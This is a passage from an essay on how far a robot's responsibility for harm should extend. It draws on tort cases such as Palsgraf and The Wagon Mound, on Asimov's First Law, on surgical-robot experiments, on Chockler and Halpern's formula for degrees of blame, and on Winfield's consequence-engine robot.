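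Starting a task also doesn't always make a later failure a cause of harm. Suppose a robot presses on a bleeding vessel that it did not injure, and then lets go. Jeff McMahan holds that someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection themselves and it needed their continued effort. The robot meets both conditions, so on his account it only allows the bleeding, even though it abandoned its task halfway. Hutler and colleagues were probably wise to write "in some cases". Letting go seems bad mainly because the surgeon was relying on the robot to hold the vessel and had turned to something else.

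### The duty that comes with an undertaking

American accident law takes this kind of reliance into account. Section 42 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law by the American Law Institute, applies to anyone who undertakes a service for a client and knows, or should know, that it will reduce the client's risk of physical harm. The provider owes the client reasonable care if carelessness would leave the client at greater risk than no service at all, or if someone relies on the service. Section 43 extends the duty to third parties, and also applies when the provider has taken over a duty that the client owed to the third party.

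Section 43 applies to a company that contracts with a hospital to retrieve sponges by robot. The hospital is the client and the patient is the third party. The nurse may rely on the robot and stop checking for sponges, and if the robot misses more of them than she did, the patient is at greater risk than before. The company has also taken over a duty that the hospital owed to the patient. Reliance, increased risk or taking over the hospital's duty would each be enough to give the company a duty of reasonable care to the patient. The duty falls on the company because a robot cannot owe one, and it does not require that every sponge be retrieved. A patient who sued would still have to prove that the sponge caused the infection.

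A duty of this kind extends no further than the service. In a case before the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, a company called Carlisle had sold and installed pumps at a depot and provided basic training in operating them. The plaintiffs argued that Carlisle owed the depot's workers more because it knew more about the hazards. The court disagreed and held that Carlisle's duty was "only as broad as its undertaking". The court applied section 324A of the previous Restatement, which has the same three grounds as section 43.

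By this reasoning, the company behind the camera robot would not owe the patient a search for sponges just because a sponge was visible on the video. The stricter standard that Hutler and colleagues suggest for reporting concerns about a patient's mental health seems to require more. If the software can already recognise a forgotten sponge, the company's ethical duty should probably go further than its legal one, because sending an alert takes almost no effort.

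### What Asimov's First Law would demand

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. The inaction clause is not limited to any particular task or place.

Suppose a robot's job is to scan each patient in theatre 3 for tagged sponges before the surgeon closes. One afternoon the operations finish early, and the robot could return to its charger. But one of the hospital's former patients probably still has a sponge inside them that the robot could find. Of the 243 sponges whose time of discovery Steelman and colleagues knew, 120 were found after the patient had gone home. Under the First Law the robot would have to work through the wards, then visit former patients at home, and then move on to other hospitals. At one forgotten object in 5,500 operations, it would scan thousands of people to find one sponge. It would also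 have to stop and help anyone it found choking on the way. If the robot is at a former patient's home when the next operation begins in theatre 3, it fails the patient it was assigned to scan.

A robot whose sphere of responsibility covers only the patients in theatre 3 can recharge its battery. The hospital may still recall former patients for a scan, but a person will have weighed the drawbacks first, and the patients can refuse.

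### The cut that the task permits

Taken literally, the First Law would also forbid the operation, because an incision injures the patient. A robot surgeon needs to tell an acceptable incision from a nicked artery. Hutler and colleagues distinguish this from weighing harms against benefits, which is a job for people. The surgeon and the patient do that weighing and agree on an operation before the robot starts, and the robot has to stay within their agreement.

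A list of tissues that the robot must never cut would not work. To remove a gallbladder, surgeons clip and then deliberately cut the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood, and the cystic duct, which drains it. An AI-generated surgical plan in *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026) recommends clipping both once they are clearly exposed, partly to prevent bleeding. But cutting the main bile duct or the artery to the liver, which are both close by, is a serious injury.

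Surgeons try to avoid mixing them up by obtaining the "critical view of safety." *MedGRPO* (2025), a paper on AI models that interpret medical video, lists its three criteria. The surgeon must properly identify the two structures, expose enough of the cystic plate (the surface where the gallbladder joins the liver), and completely clear the triangle of tissue around the duct and artery.

To tell a permitted cut from an injury, a robot therefore has to represent the structure in front of it, the stage of the operation, the conditions for moving to the next stage, the place and depth of the planned cut, and the operation the patient consented to. The same scissor movement is treatment if all of these match and an injury otherwise.

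Surgeons sometimes deliberately leave sponges in a badly injured abdomen to control bleeding, then remove them in a later operation. Steelman and colleagues excluded such cases from their study. A robot that removed every sponge it detected could restart the bleeding.

Engineers' measures of success may cover only part of this. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates the control software of surgical robots in simulation, defines success for placing the first clip in a gallbladder operation. One arm must pull on the gallbladder while the other closes the clip around the cystic duct. The clip must stay on when the applier opens, and the arms must then move back as planned. These criteria specify which duct to clip but do not mention damage to anything nearby.

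### What surgical robots do alone

Few surgical robots have so far had to make this distinction without a surgeon. According to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, but a surgeon controls every movement. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classes most commercial systems as Level 0, meaning no autonomy. Surgeons remotely controlled even the humanoid robots that recently removed a pig's gallbladder in San Diego, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

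The best-known exception is an experiment at Johns Hopkins University. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system with two layers of software. The upper layer chooses the next task or correction and expresses it in words, which the lower layer turns into movements. According to The Robot Report, the system learned from captioned videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, and then had to carry out 17 tasks that included identifying ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting with scissors. These tasks make up only one phase of a gallbladder removal. Kim and colleagues tested the system on eight gallbladders that it had not encountered in training, all outside a living body, and it succeeded on every one. Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training* reports that it was slower than a human surgeon but that its results were comparable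 to an expert's.

Accounts differ on how much help the robot had. Kim and colleagues say that it operated without human intervention, whereas heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* calls it "largely" autonomous and reports that surgeons also gave it spoken instructions. Eight successes are weak evidence of safety, since a robot that succeeded 69% of the time would still get eight out of eight in about one of every twenty sets of eight operations. Because a dead pig does not bleed or develop an infection, the experiment could not measure the harms that matter most in the sponge case.

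Later work has moved to living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained control software on these recordings and tried it on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and an instrument that cuts with electric current. The software completed the operation in three, with 15 to 34 seconds of robot control in each. In the fourth, a safety check stopped the robot before it touched any tissue, and people finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week. The trial was small and took place on a single day, and the surgeon still decided when the robot moved from one phase to the next.

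Robots have also begun to handle gauze. Yee and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a robot running software trained in a simulator picked up gauze in a live animal. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes an experiment on a pig in which a robot held the camera and helped to locate two gauze pads, which the surgeon then removed. That division of work resembles the case of the camera robot that could see a sponge but had no duty to retrieve it.

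### When to hand the decision to a person

Hutler and colleagues say that when a robot is responsible for a possible harm, it must either avoid the harm or call for human attention. To call for attention, it first has to detect that it needs help. Yee and colleagues divided their operation into four phases: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, and cutting. They had hoped that software could identify the phase from the video, but in tests on a rabbit cadaver it typically jumped ahead to the cutting phase within about 11 seconds. In the live rabbits, the software's phase matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon set the phase by pressing a key. A robot that has the phase wrong may class a harmful cut as permitted, and nothing would then prompt it to call for help.

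*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes one way to blend the surgeon's control with the robot's, shifting the balance according to the robot's certainty. This helps only if certainty drops when the software is wrong. Yee and colleagues also used simpler checks that do not depend on understanding the operation. The cutting current could flow only if the software had requested it twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed and an operator's safety switch allowed it. The robot also had to stop if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from its entry point in the abdominal wall. Under software control, the largest deviation was 0.84 millimetres.

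A sensible rule would be for the robot to ask before any step it cannot easily reverse, unless it can confirm the conditions for that step hold. Such steps include cutting the cystic duct and closing the wound when the sponge count does not match. The robot should also ask when the choice depends on what the patient would want, or when the surgeon finds something the agreed operation did not cover. If the patient is deteriorating, the surgeon may decide to close at once and look for the missing sponge later, but the robot should leave that decision to her. While it waits for an answer, the robot has to keep the patient safe. If it is pressing on a bleeding vessel, it should keep pressing until someone else takes over.

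The person who receives the decision can still get it wrong. In one of the cases that Steelman and colleagues reviewed, the count was correct, but staff ignored the detector's alarm for a sponge. A robot that only had to raise that alarm would have done its job, and the staff would be responsible for the infection. A robot that is also sewing up the wound must do more than raise an alarm, because it can stop sewing and wait for an answer.

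Quinn's view of inaction applies to the surgeon. He imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the track but lets it run on because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn says the passenger kills, since the train is running on his behalf. Similarly, a surgeon who hears the alarm and tells the robot to carry on sewing because she wants to finish on time is herself harming the patient, even if she never touches the needle.

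## The Palsgraf case and the test of foreseeability

A robot can carry out its assigned task, well within its abilities, and still set off a freak accident. The foreseeability limit should keep such accidents outside its sphere of responsibility. Hutler and colleagues introduce this limit in one sentence, which restricts the causality that people expect of a robot to "some reasonably foreseeable extent", and their only citation for it is a 1928 American court decision. They do not explain who has to foresee the harm, or how much of it must be foreseen. The decision settles only part of this, and later courts had to work out the rest.

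### The explosion on the platform

The New York Court of Appeals decided *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. Co.* in 1928. Helen Palsgraf had bought a ticket to Rockaway Beach and was standing on the platform when two men ran to catch a different train, which was already moving. One got on safely. The other, who was carrying a small package covered in newspaper, jumped aboard and seemed about to fall. A guard on the train reached out to help him in, and a guard on the platform pushed him from behind. The package fell onto the rails. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked down some scales at the other end of the platform, which struck Mrs Palsgraf. She sued the railroad and won before a jury, but the Court of Appeals reversed by four votes to three.

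In the footnote in Hutler and colleagues' paper, a railroad employee dropped an unmarked box of fireworks and the explosion startled the plaintiff, causing her to trip. In the court's account, however, the package belonged to a passenger, and Mrs Palsgraf was hurt because the scales fell on her. The footnote's mistake does not affect the holding, since the majority decided the case on what the guards could have noticed before the package fell. It would have mattered more to the dissenting judge, who considered how the explosion led to the injury.

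Suppose a robot porter had given the push. Its task was to help passengers aboard, and it could have held back, so neither its task nor its abilities would put Mrs Palsgraf's injury outside its sphere of responsibility. The injury would fall outside that sphere only if the robot could not have foreseen it. A porter with an explosives detector could have foreseen more, because the newspaper wrapping would not have hidden the danger from it.

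### Cardozo's duty and Andrews's stopping point

Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that negligence is always carelessness towards somebody. Reckless driving is wrongful on a crowded street, where anyone can see the danger to other people, but not on a race course. The guards may have wronged the passenger by damaging his package, though Cardozo doubted even that. They had not been careless towards a woman standing many feet away, because nothing about a parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to her. Cardozo compared the guards to someone who jostles a neighbour in a crowd and knocks a concealed bomb to the ground. In that case, the person who brought the bomb is the one who wrongs the people at the edge of the crowd.

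Palsgraf's lawyers asked for another hearing. The New York Court of Appeals refused, adding that even if she had stood closer to the explosion than the majority supposed, no one could reasonably have foreseen that a falling package would injure her.

Judge William Andrews, who dissented, thought that everyone owes the whole world a duty not to endanger others unreasonably. A careless person can then be liable to anyone who gets hurt, including people who did not seem to be at risk. Since the consequences of an act never really end, Andrews limited liability to harms of which the act was what lawyers call the proximate cause. He wrote that courts decline to trace events beyond a certain point for reasons of convenience, public policy and rough justice. "This is not logic," he wrote. "It is practical politics." His example was New York's rule about fires. If a negligent railroad sets a haystack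 alight, and sparks from it burn down the owner's house and the neighbour's, the owner can recover the loss and the neighbour cannot, although the fire harmed both just as directly.

Andrews offered some hints for deciding where liability should stop. A court should consider whether the harm would have happened without the careless act, whether the act led to the harm in a natural and continuous sequence, how far apart they were in time and space, and whether too many other causes, such as other people's acts, came in between. It should also consider whether a prudent person could have foreseen the result. Foreseeability was one of several considerations for Andrews, whereas Cardozo used it to decide whether there was any duty at all.

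Cardozo and Andrews disagreed about Mrs Palsgraf in large part because they started from different events. Cardozo considered what a guard could expect to result from pushing a passenger who was carrying a parcel. Andrews accepted that nobody would expect such a push to injure a woman 25 or 30 feet away. But he considered what would ordinarily follow from an explosion on a station platform, after which an injury at that distance is unsurprising.

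Cardozo's approach is more useful to a designer, who has to define a robot's sphere of responsibility before anything has gone wrong. Andrews worked backwards from a catastrophe, which a designer can't do. Yet Hutler and colleagues describe foreseeability as a limit on causality, which is closer to Andrews's view, because Cardozo said that the law of causation was "foreign to the case". He also assumed, without deciding, that someone who has been careless towards a person is liable to that person for every consequence, however extraordinary. *Palsgraf* therefore limits the people whom a robot's designers have to consider, but does very little to limit the kinds of harm.

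### From direct consequences to kinds of harm

English law had recently refused to limit liability to foreseeable kinds of harm. In *Re Polemis* (1921), men loading a ship carelessly let a rope catch some boards, and one fell into the hold. It struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, although some damage to the ship was foreseeable. The Court of Appeal held the charterers, who had hired the ship, liable for all the damage because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness.

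*Polemis* lost its authority forty years later, when the Privy Council in London decided an Australian appeal, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). Lawyers call the case *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, after the ship whose crew carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where men were welding. According to the Privy Council, the wharf's works manager stopped the welding, made enquiries, concluded that the oil would not burn in the open and let the men start again, with instructions to keep anything flammable from falling into the oil. Two days after the spill, molten metal fell from the wharf onto cotton waste floating on a piece of debris. The cotton set fire to the oil, and the wharf burned.

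The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. He also found that the oil had congealed on the wharf's slipways and interfered with their use. This damage was minor, and the wharf's owners claimed nothing for it, but it was foreseeable. Under *Polemis*, if the spill was negligent because of the foreseeable damage to the slipways, the operators would be liable for the fire as well.

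The Privy Council thought this neither logical nor just. Suppose the same unforeseeable fire damages two properties, and the oil also fouls one of them. Under *Polemis*, only the owner of the fouled property could recover for the fire. The Privy Council held instead that a negligent person is liable for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". Defendants were no longer liable for damage merely because it was direct, and they could be liable for indirect damage if they could foresee the intervening events that led to it. The judges did not consider strict liability.

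Much depended on the word "kind" in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case about a boy's accident in Edinburgh. Post Office workmen had gone on a tea break, leaving an open manhole covered by a tent and surrounded by red paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle went in to explore. The younger boy knocked a lamp into the hole, where some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded. A witness saw a flame shoot up about 30 feet. The boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

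The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim. The House of Lords, then the highest court for such cases, allowed his appeal. Lord Reid pointed out that the boy's injuries were mainly burns, which are to be expected if children get hold of paraffin lamps. It was no defence that the burns were worse than anyone would have predicted, or that a known source of danger had caused them in an unpredictable way.

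American lawyers often reach similar results with a slightly different test, called the risk standard. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the same summary of American law that covers undertakings, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The usual example is a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. If the child drops the gun and breaks her toe, the hunter is not liable for the injury, because his conduct was careless only in creating the risk that she would shoot someone. Lawyers outside America have used the idea too. *Remoteness of Damages*, a note in an Australian law journal, reports that counsel for the boy in *Hughes* argued that his accident was "within the risk created".

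### One accident with a care robot

These cases distinguish four things that someone might have to foresee: the victim, the kind of harm, the causal pathway and the extent of the harm. An accident can be surprising in any of these respects.

Suppose a care robot brings an elderly woman tea in an open mug. Its designers have allowed it to carry hot drinks at full speed. As it crosses the edge of a rug, the mug slides off the tray. The tea lands on a toy chest and drips down the back onto the woman's two-year-old great-grandson, who is hiding there and whom the robot has not detected. The tea burns him badly enough that he needs a skin graft.

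The designers could easily foresee that somebody might be within a few feet of a robot carrying tea across a sitting room, even though they had never heard of this child and the robot did not know he was there. That is enough for Cardozo's test, which covers people within the range of a visible danger and does not require anyone to identify them. A harder case is a neighbour in the flat below who falls off a stepladder when the noise of the breaking mug startles her. She is about as remote from the risk of spilled tea as Mrs Palsgraf was from the risk of a dropped parcel.

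A scald is the kind of harm anyone would worry about first. Suppose instead that the tea was lukewarm but contained almond milk from a carton labelled as cow's milk, and the boy is severely allergic to almonds. An allergic reaction is a different kind of harm from a scald, and nobody had reason to expect almonds in that carton. The reaction is therefore outside the robot's sphere if its designers follow *The Wagon Mound*. Under *Polemis*, the reaction could have been inside it, because the designers could foresee a stain on the carpet and the reaction was a direct result of the same spill.

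No designer would have predicted the path over the toy chest and down the back, but after *Hughes* that makes no difference, so long as the harm comes from the danger that made the conduct careless. Lord Reid drew a limit from an earlier case about children scalded by a tea urn. He said that if the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, the people in charge would not have been liable merely for failing to move the children out of the way. Likewise, if plaster falls onto the robot's tray and knocks the mug off, the robot's speed is irrelevant, because the accident would have happened to a slow robot too.

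The injury was also worse than the red patch on an adult's hand that the designers had imagined. This does not excuse them, since Lord Reid would treat a severe burn as a foreseeable kind of harm to an unforeseen degree. Designers should still take more trouble to prevent a harm that could be severe, and a team that had thought about toddlers would probably have fitted a lid.

A robot's sphere of responsibility should therefore depend on whether its designers could foresee the kind of harm and the sort of person who might suffer it. They should not have to foresee how the harm would happen or its extent. Hutler and colleagues' phrase could also mean that the exact chain of events must be foreseeable, but this would exclude far too much, because most accidents are surprising in their details. Designers also cannot list every way tea might reach a child, but they can list scalds as a harm and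 make the robot slow down.

### An elastic test

Whether a harm is foreseeable depends partly on how someone describes it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré criticised the test on this ground, and so did the legal scholar W. Jonathan Cardi in *Purging Foreseeability*. A broad enough description makes almost any harm foreseeable, and a detailed enough one makes almost any harm unforeseeable. The tea robot's manufacturer could say that nobody foresees tea running down the back of a toy chest, while the child's lawyer could say that everybody foresees injuries from machines that move around a house. Both would be right, but this doesn't establish whether the scald belongs in the robot's sphere.

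The judges in *Hughes* had the same difficulty. On the same facts, Lord Sorn in the Scottish court thought that the explosion differed in kind from anything foreseeable, while Lord Jenkins in the House of Lords thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance". *The Wagon Mound* is open to the same criticism, because the spill had foreseeably damaged the wharf by fouling its slipways. If the relevant kind of harm was damage to the wharf from floating oil, the fire was foreseeable. The Privy Council described the harm more narrowly, as damage by fire, and the shipowners' side won.

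The best reply to the criticism uses the risk standard. The right description of the harm comes from the reason the conduct was careless, which people can work out without knowing how the accident turned out. Leaving the manhole unattended was careless because a child might fall in or get burned by a lamp, and the boy was burned. Given the trial judge's findings about furnace oil, spilling it was careless because it would foul other people's property, not because it might catch fire. By the same reasoning, the guards in *Palsgraf* risked hurting the passenger or breaking his parcel, and the men in *Polemis* risked denting the ship or hitting someone in the hold. The standard matches the decisions in the first three cases and goes against *Polemis*, the decision the Privy Council rejected.

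The tea robot should slow down because hot liquid burns people. Its sphere of responsibility therefore includes the scalded child but not the allergic child, and we can conclude this without arguing about toy chests.

This reply makes the test less elastic, but some elasticity remains because people can also describe a risk broadly or narrowly. Someone could still insist that the lamps posed a danger of fire but not of explosion. Lord Jenkins had a good test for such a claim. He imagined that the boy had upset a lamp over himself, and it seemed wrong to him that the boy should recover damages if the lamp set his clothes alight but get nothing if it exploded in his face. Leaving someone to watch the site would have prevented either accident. Designers can use a similar check. If one lid or one speed limit would prevent two accidents for the same reason, they should probably count both as the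 same kind of harm.

Unlike judges, designers can also write the description down before anyone gets hurt. If a risk assessment lists "scalds to people near the robot", the manufacturer cannot easily claim afterwards that it had only considered spills onto the resident's lap. But the manufacturer writes the assessment and may write it too narrowly, so an omission does not prove that a harm was unforeseeable.

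### Calculating blame

Foreseeability becomes more exact if we ask how likely a harm was, given what someone believed or should have believed. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a three-step definition of this sort in *Responsibility and Blame*.

The first step is to decide what counts as a cause. Usually an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needs. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote changed the result. Chockler and Halpern therefore also count an act as a cause if it would have made the difference had some other facts changed, subject to conditions that rule out spurious causes. In the election, if five of the voters had voted the other way, each of the six remaining votes for the winner would have been decisive.

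The second step measures how close the act came to making the difference by itself. The act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the act to be decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the responsibility is 1. An act that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

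The third step brings in uncertainty. Before acting, a person considers various situations possible and gives each a probability. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over those situations:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of each situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. After they fire, the marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0. But each has a blame of 1/10, because each had a one in ten chance of being the killer.

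In the tea robot example, the act is sending the robot across the room at full speed, and the outcome is that someone gets scalded. Suppose for simplicity that every spill scalds somebody, and that the designers need to consider only three situations. In the third, the tray's grip is broken, so the mug would fall off even at low speed, but full speed would have thrown it off even with a working grip. The broken grip and the speed are each enough to cause the spill. One fact, the broken grip, would have to change before the speed made a difference, so *k* is 1 and the speed's responsibility is 1/2.

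| Situation | Responsibility of full speed for the scald | Probability the designers assumed | Probability after a proper test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug stays on the tray | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| The grip works, but full speed throws the mug off | 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| The grip is broken, and either fault would spill the tea | 1/2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| **Degree of blame** | | **0.01** | **0.08** |

Under the designers' assumptions, the degree of blame is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 + 0 × 1/2 = 0.01. But they had tested the robot only on a laboratory floor. If they had tested it on ordinary rugs, with trays used for a year, they would have found the probabilities in the last column. The degree of blame would then be 0.90 × 0 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.08, eight times as high.

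The reasonable person standard in negligence law can guide the choice between these columns. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous, his degree of blame is 0 by his own beliefs. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented and that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Judged by what he would have believed had he known of the danger and checked, his degree of blame is quite high. The definition gives a figure for either set of beliefs but does not determine which set to use. That choice is harder for a robot that keeps learning after its sale, and some writers want a different test for such machines.

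A third possibility is to judge blame by what a person believes after the event. After the accident, the designers know that full speed can throw a mug off the tray, so their degree of blame would rise again. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these states of mind as relevant. The Privy Council rejected the use of hindsight for negligence, writing that "after the event even a fool is wise" and that only the foresight of a reasonable person can determine responsibility.

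The definition also gives a sensible result for *Palsgraf*. If the passenger would have kept hold of his parcel without the push, the push has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the injury. But the guards had no reason to give an exploding parcel more than a minute probability, and Cardozo thought that even the most cautious person would have had no reason to. Their degree of blame is therefore close to 0, whether it is calculated from what they believed or from what they ought to have believed. Both measures suit Hutler and colleagues' purposes quite well. The degree of responsibility resembles their thin, causal "robot responsibility", and the degree of blame, which is an expected value, can help designers decide in advance which harms belong in the robot's sphere.

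Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their formula does not capture everything people mean by "blame". It leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter to moral blame. The formula also does not measure severity, so a figure of 0.08 would be alarming for a scalded toddler and trivial for a bumped toe. Someone still has to decide how high a figure is too high. Foreseeability also remains elastic, because the figure depends on how the outcome is described. If the designers replaced "someone gets scalded" with "someone gets hurt", they would have to add broken crockery and slippery floors, and the figure would probably rise, but they would at least have to choose a description openly.

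The value of 1/2 in the table is also a problem when the same company made the robot and the tray. The broken grip halves the responsibility of the robot's speed, but a manufacturer should not look less responsible because it made two mistakes when one would have been enough to cause the harm. It would be fairer to treat the speed and the tray as parts of a single decision to sell the robot in that condition.

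The same arithmetic is more helpful when designers apply it to safeguards. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If a tray has a single clamp, that clamp has a responsibility of 1 for keeping the mug in place, because it has no backup. With two independent clamps, either of which is strong enough alone, each has a responsibility of 1/2. A designer could look for any component with a responsibility of 1 and give it a backup. This may be slow for large models. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing the degree of responsibility belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. A robot could not rely on computing it for every cup of tea, though its designers might manage it for a simplified model of the house.

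### Do people judge by foreseeability?

The Privy Council claimed that its test "corresponds with the common conscience of mankind". Some experimental evidence supports this. In *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment*, Engelmann and Waldmann (2021) ran three experiments with 1,302 participants, varying the number of steps between an action and its outcome and how strongly each step led to the next. Participants judged more leniently when the chain was longer or its links were weaker, and Engelmann and Waldmann identified foreseeability as the crucial factor. *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, a thesis from the same university, explains that people can see an action at the start of a chain as a weaker cause of the harm, and so suppose that the agent was less able to foresee it.

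Engelmann and Waldmann found that distance had a small effect once they controlled for factors that earlier studies had mixed up with it. Knowledge that the causal links existed substantially affected judgments of permissibility and responsibility. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports a similar pattern. Participants thought that people closer to an outcome were more likely to have foreseen it. But when the experimenters also specified what those people intended, they did not replicate an effect of distance that they had found in an earlier study.

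According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the formal theory's degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively, though it does not capture everything that influences them. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) considers a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal or typical, because this is known to affect what people call a cause.

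None of this shows that people's judgments are right, and their leniency about long causal chains could be a problem with robots. The engineer who chose the tea robot's top speed may have done so two years before the accident and in another country, with a shop, a family and several software updates between her decision and the scald. People may assume she could not have foreseen it. But if her team had tested the robot on rugs and watched the mug slide off, she could have foreseen the scald better than anyone present at the accident.

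## Robots that predict harm to people

A robot cannot avoid a danger that its software does not detect, even if its designers foresaw it. The designers of a robot that serves tea may know that hot drinks scald children, but the robot still needs some way to detect a child in the room, or to slow down when it might have missed one. Engineers have tried to help robots predict harm by having them simulate what will happen next and by giving them stored knowledge about what injures people.

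### A robot, a hole and a stand-in for a person

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, equipped a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", a program that simulates the robot and its surroundings. For each action the robot could take next, the engine predicts what would happen to the robot and anyone nearby, and rates the danger. The robot's ordinary controller then uses the ratings to choose an action.

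They explain the ratings with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. A rating of 0 means safe, 4 might mean a low-speed collision, and 10 means a probable fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |
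| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |

A robot that protected only itself would turn left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues added a rule that overrides self-protection. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that leaves the person in the least danger, which here means turning right and bumping into her.

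In the experiment, a second robot, called H, stood in for the person, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software. H could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole. The robot with the consequence engine, called A, received every robot's position from a tracking system. A's simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in each half-second it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to look ten seconds ahead for each of 30 possible actions.

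In the first of three trials, A was alone and always reached its goal without falling into the hole. In the second, H headed straight for the hole, and A left its route and intercepted H in every run. The third added another stand-in, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58% of the time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that A saved one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

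In those 14 failures, A had enough time to save one of the two robots. Videos showed that it would start towards one, detect the danger to the other almost immediately, and turn. The engine recalculated every half-second and nothing committed A to its previous choice, so it could run out of time to save either. Most of its successes were due to small chance differences in timing that made one robot appear to be in danger first.

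Winfield and his colleagues left out a tie-breaking rule because they wanted to see how the robot would handle an evenly balanced dilemma, and because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom to save. But engineers could add a rule against switching back and forth without an ethicist's help. A reader of the blog post quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which a robot facing two equal evils picks one at random and sticks to it. Robot A never failed when it had only one robot to save, so with Asimov's rule it would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run.

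The experiment showed that a simple robot can predict harm to someone else and act on the prediction in time. The task was much easier than the same job would be in a house. The researchers gave A the hole's location, and A could not have responded if the hole had moved. The rescues also depended on H swerving away from obstacles, which a person looking at a phone may not do.

The rule resembles Asimov's First Law more than it does the principle of nonmaleficence, as Winfield and colleagues partly acknowledge. It requires a robot to collide with someone to prevent a worse injury and, like the First Law, applies regardless of the robot's task.

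Later work made the scoring more explicit. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), each action's score is a weighted sum that accounts for how near the action brings the robot to its goal, whether it endangers the robot or a "human", and how close it brings the robot to the humans. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers then converted these scores into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it, so that they could formally check the robot's choices. A later version, on humanoid Nao robots, simulated only a sample of the possible actions, which saves computing time but means the robot may never consider the safest one.

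### What makes an object dangerous

A's designers had in effect answered the hardest question by labelling the hole as dangerous, but nobody labels the hazards in a family's living room. In *Deciding Machines*, Ariel Greenberg (2020) asks what a robot would have to recognise to obey the first clause of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. It would have to recognise what a human being is, how one gets injured, and which things cause injury. Ordinary image-labelling software can label a knife and a toddler in the same picture without identifying the knife as a danger to the toddler.

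Greenberg, one of Hutler's co-authors, proposes what he calls moral-scene assessment. The robot identifies who in the scene could suffer, and what might endanger or help them, before choosing how to interact with them. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), which he co-wrote, mentions an accident at the Moscow Open in which a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger. Such a robot needs to distinguish a finger from a chess piece and represent that a grip suitable for a chess piece can break a finger.

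This assessment draws on what Hutler and colleagues call a harm ontology, a structured catalogue that links objects, their properties and people's vulnerabilities. One member of the team was developing it as a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by labelled links. Similar graphs already help software infer what people can do with an object, such as sit on it or drink from it. The harm ontology adds the links needed to infer how the object could hurt somebody.

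Suppose a robot is tidying a room and there is a coin on the carpet.

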